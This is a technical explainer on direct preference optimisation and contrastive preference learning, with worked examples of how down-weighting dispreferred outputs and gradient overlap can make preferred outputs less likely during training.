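# Down-weighting dispreferred outputs in preference optimisation

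## Preferred and dispreferred outputs in log-sigmoid losses

Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons instead of on correct answers. A person, or another model, looks at two outputs for the same input and marks the better one. Training then shifts probability towards the better output and away from the worse. Developers use the technique in the late stages of training language models, and robotics researchers use it to train control policies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for language models, direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced its close relative in robotics, contrastive preference learning (CPL).

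Both methods minimise a log-sigmoid loss with one term for the preferred output and one for the dispreferred output. The standard versions weight the two terms equally. Several research groups now give the dispreferred term a smaller weight, because the standard loss constrains the gap between the two outputs but not their absolute probabilities.

### Comparison pairs

A comparison pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred output y+ and a dispreferred output y-. Much of the literature calls the two outputs "chosen" and "rejected". In an example from Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of an open-source training library, the prompt is "The sky is", the preferred output is "blue." and the dispreferred output is "green." Any other string the model could produce for this prompt, such as "grey.", is an unseen output, and the pair contains no judgement about it.

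In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, a language model answers each prompt twice and human labellers pick the answer they prefer. Public datasets often don't use human labellers. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains that for UltraFeedback, a dataset used throughout this literature, several language models answered the same prompt and GPT-4 chose between their answers.

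In robotics an output is a segment, a run of states and the actions taken in them. Hejna and colleagues cut 64-step segments from recordings of mediocre policies on six simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer. They had no human labels for these tasks, so they judged which segment was better using the value estimates of a separate policy trained to a 100% success rate. The two segments being compared need not start from the same state, unlike two answers in a language dataset, which always share a prompt.

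### The log-probability of a whole output

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given everything before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these numbers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here π is the policy, meaning the model under training, and y_<t are the tokens before position t. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, their product is 0.04, and their logarithms, −0.69, −0.22 and −2.30, add up to about −3.22. These logarithms are measured in nats, and a fall of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7. A 300-token answer that averages −1 nat per token has a log-probability of −300, so changes of ten or twenty nats during training are less unusual than they sound.

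Every token enters the sum with the same weight. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAW-PO* that a correct intermediate calculation in a dispreferred answer is therefore penalised as much as the one wrong digit that made the answer worse.

For a robot segment, the sum is over actions, Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t | s_t), where s_t is the state, a_t is the action and γ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. The sum excludes the environment's behaviour because the policy controls only the actions.

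### From a learned reward to the policy's own log-probabilities

To learn from choices, one needs an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. Each output has a score r, and the probability that a judge picks y1 over y2 is

P(y1 over y2) = exp r(y1) / [exp r(y1) + exp r(y2)] = σ(r(y1) − r(y2))

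where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing.

Before DPO, the standard recipe was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fitted a separate reward model by minimising −log σ(r(y+) − r(y-)) over the comparison pairs. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's reward, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from a reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. Rafailov and colleagues saw that the second step has a known solution:

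π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a normalising constant, a sum over every possible output, which makes it far too expensive to compute for a language model. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

Both outputs in a pair share the prompt, so β · log Z(x) is the same for each and drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. Write ρ(y) for the log-ratio, log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). The DPO loss for one pair is then

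L_DPO = −log σ( β · [ρ(y+) − ρ(y-)] )

DPO thus replaces the learned reward with β times the log-ratio, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

CPL's formula is similar but rests on a different assumption about how people judge segments. Hejna and colleagues doubt that people score a segment by the reward it collects. If a robot is rewarded only at the goal, a segment where it moves towards the goal without reaching it collects the same reward as one where it moves away, but a person would not rate the two equally. They assume instead that people judge by regret, which is how far a segment falls short of optimal behaviour. Negative regret is the sum of the actions' advantages, where an action's advantage measures how it compares with what the optimal policy would do in that state.

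In the version of reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness in the policy, the optimal advantage of an action equals α · log π(a | s), with α a temperature. CPL therefore puts α times the policy's own log-probability where a learned advantage would stand. Training adjusts the policy directly, with no reward or value function to learn:

L_CPL = −log σ( α · Σ γ^t log π(a_t+ | s_t+) − α · Σ γ^t log π(a_t- | s_t-) )

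This basic form has no reference policy, so a segment's score is only its discounted log-probability. Hejna and colleagues also give a variant with a reference policy, and derive DPO as the special case where segments are one step long, start from the same state and carry a penalty for departing from the reference. The temperature α plays the same role in CPL as β does in DPO.

### One loss by hand

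Computing a DPO loss takes four numbers, the log-probability of each output under each of the two models. Take an invented pair some way into training:

| | Trained model | Reference policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred output y+ | −11.5 | −12.0 | +0.5 |
| Dispreferred output y- | −13.0 | −11.0 | −2.0 |

The reference policy gave the worse answer the higher probability. Training has since raised the better answer's log-probability by 0.5 nats and lowered the worse answer's by 2, so the log-ratios differ by 0.5 − (−2.0) = 2.5. With the default β = 0.1 from Rafailov and colleagues, the margin (the quantity inside the log-sigmoid) is 0.25. The sigmoid of 0.25 is 0.562, so the loss is −log 0.562 = 0.576.

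Before the first update the trained model and the reference policy are the same, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Most of the reduction in loss on this pair came from lowering the probability of y-, the dispreferred output.

### The gradient

The derivative shows what a training step does. Call the margin m. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference policy is frozen, so its terms have no gradient, and the gradient of m is β times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. By the chain rule,

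∇L_DPO = −β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y+ | x) − ∇log π(y- | x)]

Gradient descent pushes log π(y+) up and log π(y-) down with the same coefficient, β · σ(−m). Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this symmetry explicit in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* by writing the DPO loss as a positive and a negative part with a common weight.

The shared factor σ(−m) measures how far the model still is from ranking the pair correctly with confidence. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) works through the same derivative for a simplified model: the factor starts at 1/2 for every pair and shrinks continuously as the margin grows. In the example above it has reached 0.438. At a margin of 5 it would be below 0.007, and the pair would have almost stopped contributing. The reference policy acts on a DPO update only through this factor. (Anyone checking the derivation should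 use the main text of Rafailov and colleagues, because their appendix swaps the two log-ratios and so prints a factor that grows with the margin.)

Equal coefficients on the preferred and dispreferred outputs do not guarantee equal effects. Dutulescu and colleagues note that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's raw output scores has absolute values that sum to 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This sum is 0.02 for a token with probability 0.99 and 1.8 for one with probability 0.1. The two outputs also share the same parameters, so changing the probability of one generally changes the probability of the other.

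Rafailov and colleagues tested an "unlikelihood" baseline, which raises log π(y+) and lowers log π(y-) without the sigmoid factor that would weaken both updates. On prompts asking for a summary of a forum post, the resulting model produced long runs of the word "when". They attribute this to unconstrained minimisation of the dispreferred likelihood, which is plausible because a text's log-probability cannot exceed zero but has no lower bound.

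### Separate coefficients: λ and β

The sigmoid factor slows both pushes together. To weaken only the push on the dispreferred output, one multiplies its term by a weight λ:

L_λ = −log σ( β · [ρ(y+) − λ · ρ(y-)] )

Setting λ = 1 gives standard DPO, and λ = 0 removes the dispreferred output from the loss. Yang and colleagues use this form for language models. Hejna and colleagues put the same weight on the dispreferred segment in CPL, where it multiplies the log-probability itself because there is no reference policy to subtract. The gradient becomes

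∇L_λ = −β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y+ | x) − λ · ∇log π(y- | x)]

with m now the weighted margin. It is easy to confuse λ with β, since both are small positive numbers that multiply log-ratios. The pair from the worked example separates them:

| β | λ | Margin | Push up on y+ | Push down on y- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.046 | 0.023 |
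| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0 |

The last two columns give the coefficients on the two gradients. Changing β rescales both and leaves them equal. Changing λ alters their ratio. It also slightly increases the coefficient on the preferred output's gradient, because the weighted margin is smaller here, which makes the shared factor larger.

β controls how far the policy moves from the reference. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for users of the company's training service, recommends starting at 0.1 and describes higher values as more conservative. The higher β in the table gives the stronger push, but as training proceeds that push also fades after less drift. The shared factor drops below 1% once the margin passes about 4.6, which requires the two log-ratios to drift 46 nats apart at β = 0.1 but only about 9 nats at β = 0.5. A low β therefore lets the policy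 move further from the reference, and Dutulescu and colleagues found that the performance of standard DPO fell sharply as they lowered it. Raising β limits this movement, but it restrains the preferred output along with the dispreferred one.

The constant β · log Z(x) cancels in the DPO derivation only because the two rewards have equal weight. If the dispreferred reward has a weight λ other than 1, a term β · (1 − λ) · log Z(x) remains, which the weighted loss omits. The weighted loss is therefore no longer the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the reward that DPO started from, and it has to be justified by its effects in training.

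A practitioner training on comparison pairs has to decide how hard to push the dispreferred output down, even if only by accepting the default weight of 1. That default may not always be best. Yang and colleagues report that a weight below 1 left preferred answers more probable than DPO did, but with a smaller gap between preferred and dispreferred answers. Wang and colleagues change the strength of the upward push on preferred answers relative to the downward push on dispreferred ones as training proceeds.

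## Why the loss can fall while the preferred output becomes less likely

The DPO and CPL losses depend only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred outputs. If training subtracts ten nats from both, the margin and the loss stay the same, but each output becomes about 22,000 times less likely. Probabilities must sum to one, so the lost probability moves to other outputs. When a prompt has only one comparison pair, all of those other outputs are unseen.

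In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, a low DPO loss means training has raised the ratio of the preferred output's probability to the dispreferred output's above its value under the reference policy. They point out that both probabilities may fall while this ratio rises, and that the preferred output may still be less likely than the dispreferred one.

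### Policies with the same loss

Hejna and colleagues give a very small example in an appendix. A robot has one state and three possible actions, and the dataset compares only the first two. Suppose the judges preferred action 1 in c1 comparisons and action 2 in c2. The CPL loss is then lowest when

α · [log π(a1) − log π(a2)] = log(c1 / c2)

This condition fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared actions but does not constrain the probability of action 3. If the judges split evenly, the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) are both optimal, even though the second takes the unseen action 80% of the time. Both have a loss of 0.693 per comparison, as does every other policy that gives the first two actions equal probability.

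Nobody judged action 3, so it could be better than the other two or much worse. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL always learns the optimal policy for some reward function. The policy (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) is optimal if action 3's advantage exceeds that of each other action by α · log 8, and no comparison in the dataset contradicts such a reward.

The paper argues elsewhere that CPL avoids a familiar problem with learned rewards, where adding a constant to every reward changes no preference. A policy's probabilities must sum to one, which rules out adding a constant to every log-probability. But this constraint helps little when some actions are unseen. In the three-action example, multiplying both compared probabilities by 0.2 adds the same constant to their log-probabilities, and the unseen action receives the remaining probability.

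The general version uses a matrix X with one row per comparison and one column per state-action pair. An entry is γ^t if the pair occurs at step t of the preferred segment, −γ^t if it occurs at step t of the dispreferred segment, and 0 otherwise. The margins for the whole dataset are α · X · log π. Adding any vector u in the null space of X (Xu = 0) to log π changes no margin.

In the three-action example, every row of X is (1, −1, 0) or its negative. The null space contains (1, 1, 0), which moves both compared actions by the same amount, and (0, 0, 1), which moves only the unseen action. Together, these moves can turn (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) into (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) without changing the loss. Hejna and colleagues construct the general case the same way. They start from an optimal policy, add a null-space vector that changes some compared actions, and then adjust one unseen action in each affected state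 until the probabilities sum to one again. This adjustment doesn't change the loss because an unseen action's column in X contains only zeros.

The dimension of the null space is at least the number of columns in X minus the number of rows, which is enormous for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt has about 10^47 possible ten-token answers, and a typical dataset compares two of them. A neural network cannot set all these probabilities independently because they depend on shared parameters. This limits which of the tied policies a given network can represent, but those policies still have the same loss.

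The ties disappear when every action can appear on both sides of a comparison. Choi, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents*, train small agents with a preference loss that has no reference policy. They prove that under this condition the best scores are unique up to one constant added to all of them, and that constant is fixed because probabilities must sum to one.

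### Why suppression is the cheaper route

In the three-action example the judges disagreed, so there was a best ratio for the policy to match. When every judgement points the same way, a larger ratio always gives a lower loss. With β = 1 and no reference policy, the loss for one pair simplifies to log(1 + π(y-) / π(y+)). Compare two policies:

| | Preferred output | Dispreferred output | Unseen outputs | Loss |
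|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 |
| Policy B | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.959 | 0.025 |

Policy B produces the preferred output one-fifteenth as often as policy A, yet its loss is about one-sixteenth as large.

Policy A could not match that loss by raising the probability of the preferred output alone. With the dispreferred output at 0.30, the preferred output can rise to 0.70 at most, which gives a loss of 0.357. Lowering the probability of the dispreferred output can increase the margin without limit, because the logarithm falls without bound as a probability approaches zero. Each halving adds 0.69 to the margin, so going from 0.002 to 0.001 improves it as much as going from 0.30 to 0.15, even though it moves only a thousandth of the total probability. The loss can therefore fall while the preferred output loses most of its probability, provided the dispreferred output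 loses a larger fraction.

The loss does not rank policy B above a good policy. The policy (0.999, 0.001, 0) has a loss of about 0.001. But a policy that gives the preferred output 0.04 and the dispreferred output 0.00004 also has a loss of about 0.001, even though it puts about 96% of its probability on outputs that nobody compared.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the dispreferred term dominates the standard loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to each output's probability has size β · σ(−m) divided by that probability, so the slope is steeper for the less likely output. In the paper's example, the reference policy gives the preferred output a probability of 0.4 and the dispreferred output 0.1. The slope for the dispreferred output is therefore four times as steep at the start of training, and this imbalance grows as the model learns to rank the pair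 correctly. The paper's map of the loss shows the lowest values wherever the dispreferred probability is close to zero, whatever the preferred probability. At β = 1, raising the preferred probability to 0.9 and leaving the dispreferred one at 0.1 gives a loss of 0.368, while halving the preferred probability to 0.2 and cutting the dispreferred one to 0.001 gives a loss of 0.020.

This description of the loss is sound as long as the preferred probability stays above zero. Cho and colleagues also claim, less convincingly, that the steep slope near zero causes unbounded updates. Training adjusts a language model's raw output scores instead of its probabilities, and the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to those scores is bounded. The training updates are therefore smaller than the slope near zero suggests.

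They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of preferred and dispreferred answers both fell, the dispreferred ones faster. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both can fall in Pythia-410M, another small model, even as the separation between them improves. A hundred passes over a small sample is far more repetition than usual, so the Qwen run is better evidence that DPO can lower both probabilities than of how far an ordinary run would lower them.

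Cho and colleagues also found that the combined probability of the two answers declined, and they infer that probability moved to unseen outputs. But unseen outputs already held practically all the probability before training, since a 300-token answer with a log-probability of −300 has a probability of about 10^−130. A drop in the probability of two such answers therefore hardly matters unless similar answers also become less likely. Cho and colleagues think this probably happens but did not measure it in that analysis.

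### A policy over continuous actions

Robot policies often choose actions from a Gaussian distribution whose mean the network sets. Suppose an action is a single number, the preferred action is 0, the dispreferred action is 1, and the policy has mean μ and a fixed variance of 1. Up to a constant, the log-density of an action a is −(a − μ)² / 2. With a temperature of α = 1, the margin is

m = [(1 − μ)² − μ²] / 2 = (1 − 2μ) / 2

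The squared terms cancel and leave a straight line, so the margin grows for as long as μ falls.

| Mean μ | Margin | Loss | Density at the preferred action, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.61 |
| −3 | 3.5 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| −10 | 10.5 | 0.00003 | 2 × 10^−22 |

A sensible policy would centre on the preferred action, at μ = 0, where the loss is 0.474 and still falling as μ decreases. As μ drops below 0, the mean moves away from both actions, but the loss keeps falling because the dispreferred action is always farther from the mean.

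In the gradient, the preferred term pulls the mean μ back towards 0 and the dispreferred term pushes it away from 1, each with a strength proportional to the mean's distance from that point. At μ = −10 the pull is 10 and the push is 11, and at every μ below zero the push is larger by exactly 1. This difference between push and pull is constant only because λ = 1, which makes the parts of the two terms that depend on μ cancel exactly. Only the shared sigmoid factor slows the drift, and that factor never reaches zero, so the drift never stops.

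This is worse than the three-action case, where a policy could reach a low loss without making the preferred action less likely. Beyond μ = 0, the loss can fall only if the preferred action becomes less likely, because the Gaussian's width is fixed and only its mean can change.

When actions have several dimensions, there is again a null space. If the variance is the same in every direction, the margin depends on the mean only through its position along the line through the preferred and dispreferred actions. For an arm with seven joints, one comparison leaves six directions in which the mean can move without changing the loss.

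### Optimal policies that rarely produce a preferred output

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove a result of this kind for DPO with a reference policy. Building on work by Azar and colleagues, they trace the problem to the Bradley-Terry model. If the data contain only one judgement on a pair, the observed preference is 100%. Under Bradley-Terry, a preference of 100% requires an infinite difference in reward, which in turn requires the dispreferred output to have zero probability.

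A theorem by Fisch and colleagues assumes that no output occurs in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each output. The loss then approaches its minimum exactly when the total probability of all dispreferred outputs goes to zero while every preferred output keeps some probability above zero. A probability of one in a billion is enough for a preferred output, and the remaining probability can go to outputs that appear nowhere in the dataset. They compare this to overfitting, except that the model almost stops producing the preferred outputs it was trained on.

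The assumption that outputs never recur matters less than it may seem. Suppose judges consistently rank three answers to a prompt. The loss approaches zero as each answer's probability becomes negligible relative to that of the answer ranked above it, and even the top answer can be unlikely as long as its probability stays above zero. The assumption of a separate parameter for each output is harder to accept. Fisch and colleagues defend it by pointing out that models have billions of parameters and datasets have far fewer comparisons. But having many parameters does not make outputs independent, and the probabilities of two answers that share most of their words will tend to rise and fall together.

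They therefore also study a policy in which outputs do share parameters, a bag-of-words model that gives each word a score and ignores word order. In an invented example, the vocabulary has five words ("the", "cat", "dog", "sat", "down"), and "the cat sat down" is preferred to "the dog sat down". The three shared words cancel in the gradient, so DPO raises the score of "cat", lowers the score of "dog" by the same amount and leaves the other scores unchanged.

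Before training, every four-word string has a probability of 0.16%. Once the score of "cat" has risen by 3 and that of "dog" has fallen by 3, the string "cat cat cat cat" has a probability of 57%. The probability of the preferred sentence rises a little at first and then drops to 0.007%, because "the", "sat" and "down" become less likely as "cat" becomes more likely. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that probability moves from the preferred output to strings made only of the words that most distinguish it from the dispreferred one. Real language models predict each word from its context and need not collapse in this way, but the example shows that sharing parameters does not by itself prevent the collapse.

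### Whether the reference policy prevents this

A natural reply is that the drift penalty in DPO's derivation should prevent this. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The KL penalty sums over every possible output, including those absent from the preference data. A policy that moves nearly all its probability to an output that is unlikely under the reference policy therefore incurs a large penalty. If DPO is equivalent to maximising reward minus this penalty, such a degenerate policy should never be optimal.

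The reply is correct about the original objective, but the DPO loss on a finite dataset does not contain this sum. For each pair, the loss includes the reference policy's probabilities for y+ and y-, but not for unseen outputs. The ratio of π_ref(y+) to π_ref(y-) shifts the margin by a constant.

To test this, take policy A from above, (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), as the reference policy, with β = 1:

| Trained policy | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference, in nats |
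|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.06, 0.03, 0.91) | 0.693 | 1.80 |
| (0.04, 0.001, 0.959) | 0.049 | 2.05 |

The second policy has cut both compared outputs to a tenth of their reference probability. It has drifted a long way, but its loss is the same as before training. The third policy, policy B, has drifted further and has a much lower loss. With a reference policy of mean μ0 and the same variance, the margin in the Gaussian example becomes μ0 − μ, which still grows without limit as μ falls.

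A reference policy sets the starting ratio between the probabilities of the compared outputs, but it does not fix their total probability. Choi and colleagues consider a teacher model that chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10%. The preferred and dispreferred examples both come from this distribution, so the comparisons carry no real preference. A loss without a reference policy flattens the probabilities to 50% each, whereas a loss with one has its optimum at the reference probabilities.

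*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for DPO in general. Methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons apply the KL penalty only where they have data, so the true divergence can be unbounded if the data leave part of the output space uncovered. Reinforcement learning from human feedback avoids this problem because the policy generates its own outputs during training, so any odd new answer it starts producing incurs the penalty. The paper also notes that the usual claim that the two methods are equivalent requires DPO's implicit reward to be accurate for every possible output, which it describes as unrealistic.

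More data would keep the preferred response's probability from falling to zero only under certain conditions. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a single optimum when every possible response has some chance of entering a comparison. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum gives every compared response a nonzero probability if the reference policy does, because even a poor response wins occasionally. Real datasets meet neither condition, because they cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses and, with one judgement per pair, never record the worse response's occasional wins.

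Collecting more comparisons of the same kind fixes only the second problem. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that even with unlimited comparisons, DPO leaves the policy undetermined on outputs that the data source never produces. The equivalence between policy and reward also assumes that the model is flexible enough. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) derives the equivalence for a tabular policy, which, unlike a language model, has a free parameter for every prompt-response pair.

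Raising β restrains drift in practice but does not solve the problem. Fisch and colleagues prove that their result holds for every β above zero, so β can change how quickly training approaches a degenerate policy but not whether such a policy is optimal. Training runs are finite, and the sigmoid factor weakens the updates long before any probability reaches zero, but that factor depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. A gap of 46 nats could mean that the preferred output's log-ratio held steady while the other fell by 46, or that they fell by 100 and 146.

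If the reference policy acted as an anchor, at least some preferred responses that lost probability early in training should recover later. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that, in its main experiment, 99.63% of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch kept falling in probability in each of the next three. The figure was 4.21% under SquaredPO, a modified loss that strengthens the pull towards the reference policy as a preferred response loses probability.

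## Which training pairs cause likelihood displacement

Even if a loss permits a bad policy, training may never reach it. Gradient descent starts at the reference policy and moves in small steps. Whether those steps make the preferred output less likely depends on the two outputs in the pair and how the model's parameters link them. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as training that lowers the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred outputs in the dataset. They call it benign if the probability moves to outputs about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

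### One pair with free logits

A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In a toy model with one prompt and a few possible outputs, each output has its own adjustable logit. A gradient step that only raises log π(y+) adds to the logit of y+ and also subtracts from every logit, including that of y+, in proportion to its output's probability. A step that only lowers log π(y-) subtracts from the logit of y- and adds to every logit in the same proportion. DPO weights the two terms equally, so the proportional changes cancel, and the combined step raises the logit of y+ by some amount s and lowers the logit of y- by s.

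A step that raises the preferred output's score by s and lowers the dispreferred output's score by s always increases the preferred output's probability. Its exponentiated score grows by a factor of e^s, while the total grows by a smaller factor because no other score rises. For example, if the preferred, dispreferred and unseen outputs start with probabilities of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), a step of s = 0.5 changes them to (0.78, 0.14, 0.08). The policy (0.04, 0.001, 0.959) also has a very low loss, but no series of these steps can reach it from the same start.

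With free logits, a preferred output can lose probability only because of other pairs for the same prompt. Suppose judges rank three outputs, so that the middle one wins one comparison and loses another. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, a gradient step raises an output's probability if the output has won a larger share of its comparisons than the current model predicts, and lowers it if the share is smaller. The middle output has won half of its comparisons, so its probability falls whenever the model predicts more than half. A model with finite log-ratios always predicts a share below 100%, so an output that won its only comparison should always gain probability.

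This rule ignores any connection between responses. In the paper's experiments, the result of one gradient step on a single pair with a language model matched the rule, except that a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely. After one step on a whole batch of pairs, many of the preferred responses became less likely. The paper attributes this partly to correlations in meaning, which let an update for one response change the probability of another.

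### Gradient overlap

Let g+ and g- be the gradients of log π(y+) and log π(y-) with respect to all the model's parameters. A DPO step moves the parameters by c · (g+ − g-), where c is the learning rate times β · σ(−m). For a small step, the change in each log-probability is the inner product of its gradient with this movement:

change in log π(y+) ≈ c · ( ‖g+‖² − ⟨g+, g-⟩ )

change in log π(y-) ≈ c · ( ⟨g+, g-⟩ − ‖g-‖² )

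The inner product ⟨g+, g-⟩ is the gradient overlap. The preferred output becomes less likely when the overlap exceeds the squared norm of that output's gradient. For example, if the squared gradient norms are 1 for the preferred output and 4 for the dispreferred one, and the overlap is 1.5, then in units of c the preferred log-probability changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the dispreferred one by 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. The gap between them widens by 2, so the loss falls. To first order the gap always widens, by ‖g+ − g-‖² in the same units, so a falling loss does not show whether the preferred output has become less likely.

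Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling gradient entanglement. There are three cases:

| Gradient overlap | Preferred output | Dispreferred output |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
| Above ‖g+‖², below ‖g-‖² | Falls | Falls |
| Above ‖g-‖², below ‖g+‖² | Rises | Rises |

The overlap cannot exceed both squared norms, because an inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms. The preferred output can therefore fall only if the dispreferred output has the larger gradient and the two gradients point in similar directions. Gradients tend to be larger for outputs with more tokens and for outputs whose tokens are unlikely. A pair deserves suspicion, then, if the dispreferred answer resembles the preferred one but is longer or less probable. (A dispreferred weight below 1 shrinks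 the overlap term in the first equation, so the preferred output tolerates more overlap before it falls.)

Yuan and colleagues argue that pairs of single-token answers should behave well and that a shared ending tends to lower the preferred answer's probability. To see how an ending can do this, suppose two answers differ in their first token and then continue identically. The preferred and dispreferred first tokens have free logits and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, so the preferred token gains 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 in log-probability per unit step. Each later token has a probability of 0.7 after the preferred start and 0.4 after the dispreferred start, and both contexts share a single adjustable logit.

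For each later token, the preferred term pushes the shared logit up with strength 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the dispreferred term pushes it down with strength 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The logit drops by 0.3, which lowers the preferred answer's log-probability by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Ten such tokens lower it by 0.9, more than the first token raised it. Yuan and colleagues tested their argument on sentiment data with GPT-2. They report that the overlap for pairs with a shared ending did not cross the threshold, so the experiment is weak evidence for the exact condition.

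### Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never"

Razin and colleagues found large falls in the preferred answer's probability even when answers were a single token. They used a dataset of statements with which a model must agree or disagree in one token. They first gave three models supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the preferred tokens. Then they ran DPO ten times, each time on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token before training and at its lowest.

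| Model | Pair | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", and variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
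| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and variants of "sure" |

When the preferred and dispreferred tokens had opposite meanings, the probability shifted to versions of the preferred word with different capitalisation or a leading space, which is harmless. When the two tokens meant roughly the same thing, much of the probability shifted to words with the opposite meaning.

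These results are consistent with the argument about free logits, because a language model's logits are not free. The network turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding. Each token z has its own vector, the unembedding W_z, and its logit is the inner product of W_z and h, so every token's logit depends on the same h. DPO moves h in the direction W_y+ − W_y-, which raises the logit of any token whose unembedding has a positive inner product with that direction.

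An invented two-dimensional example shows how "Yes" can gain probability. The first coordinate runs from negation to affirmation, and "Never" is further towards negation than "No". The direction from "Never" to "No" is (0.5, −1), and its positive first component points towards "Yes".

| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | (−1, 0) | 0.85 | −0.50 | −0.04 |
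| "Never" | (−1.5, 1) | 0.05 | −1.75 | −1.29 |
| "Yes" | (1, 0) | 0.10 | +0.50 | +0.96 |

The step moves the hidden embedding h away from "Never", and so away from negation in general. As a result, "No" falls a little and "Yes" rises a lot. Training also adjusts the unembeddings, which pushes "No" up, but this example leaves that out. Displacement occurs when the movement of h outweighs this effect.

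Razin and colleagues prove the general version for one pair of single-token answers. The log-probability of y+ falls faster the larger this sum is:

⟨W_y+, W_y-⟩ + Σ_z π(z | x) · ⟨W_z, W_y+ − W_y-⟩

where z runs over all the other tokens. The inner product at the front is large when the preferred and dispreferred tokens have similar unembeddings. The sum over z is large when likely tokens lie in the direction of the update. Those same inner products determine which tokens gain most.

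### Scoring pairs by their hidden embeddings

For answers of several tokens, the hidden embeddings at each position matter too. Razin and colleagues treat these embeddings as parameters that training can adjust directly, a common simplification that leaves out the network that computes them. From this they derive the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = ⟨H+, H-⟩ − ‖H+‖²

H+ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the preferred answer, and H- is the same sum for the dispreferred answer. The CHES score has the same form as the first-order condition, an overlap minus a squared norm, but uses hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's likelihood. In the exact result, each pair of positions has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues found that most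 of these coefficients were positive in practice and set them all to one. Because of that simplification, CHES can rank training pairs but has no natural cut-off, even at zero.

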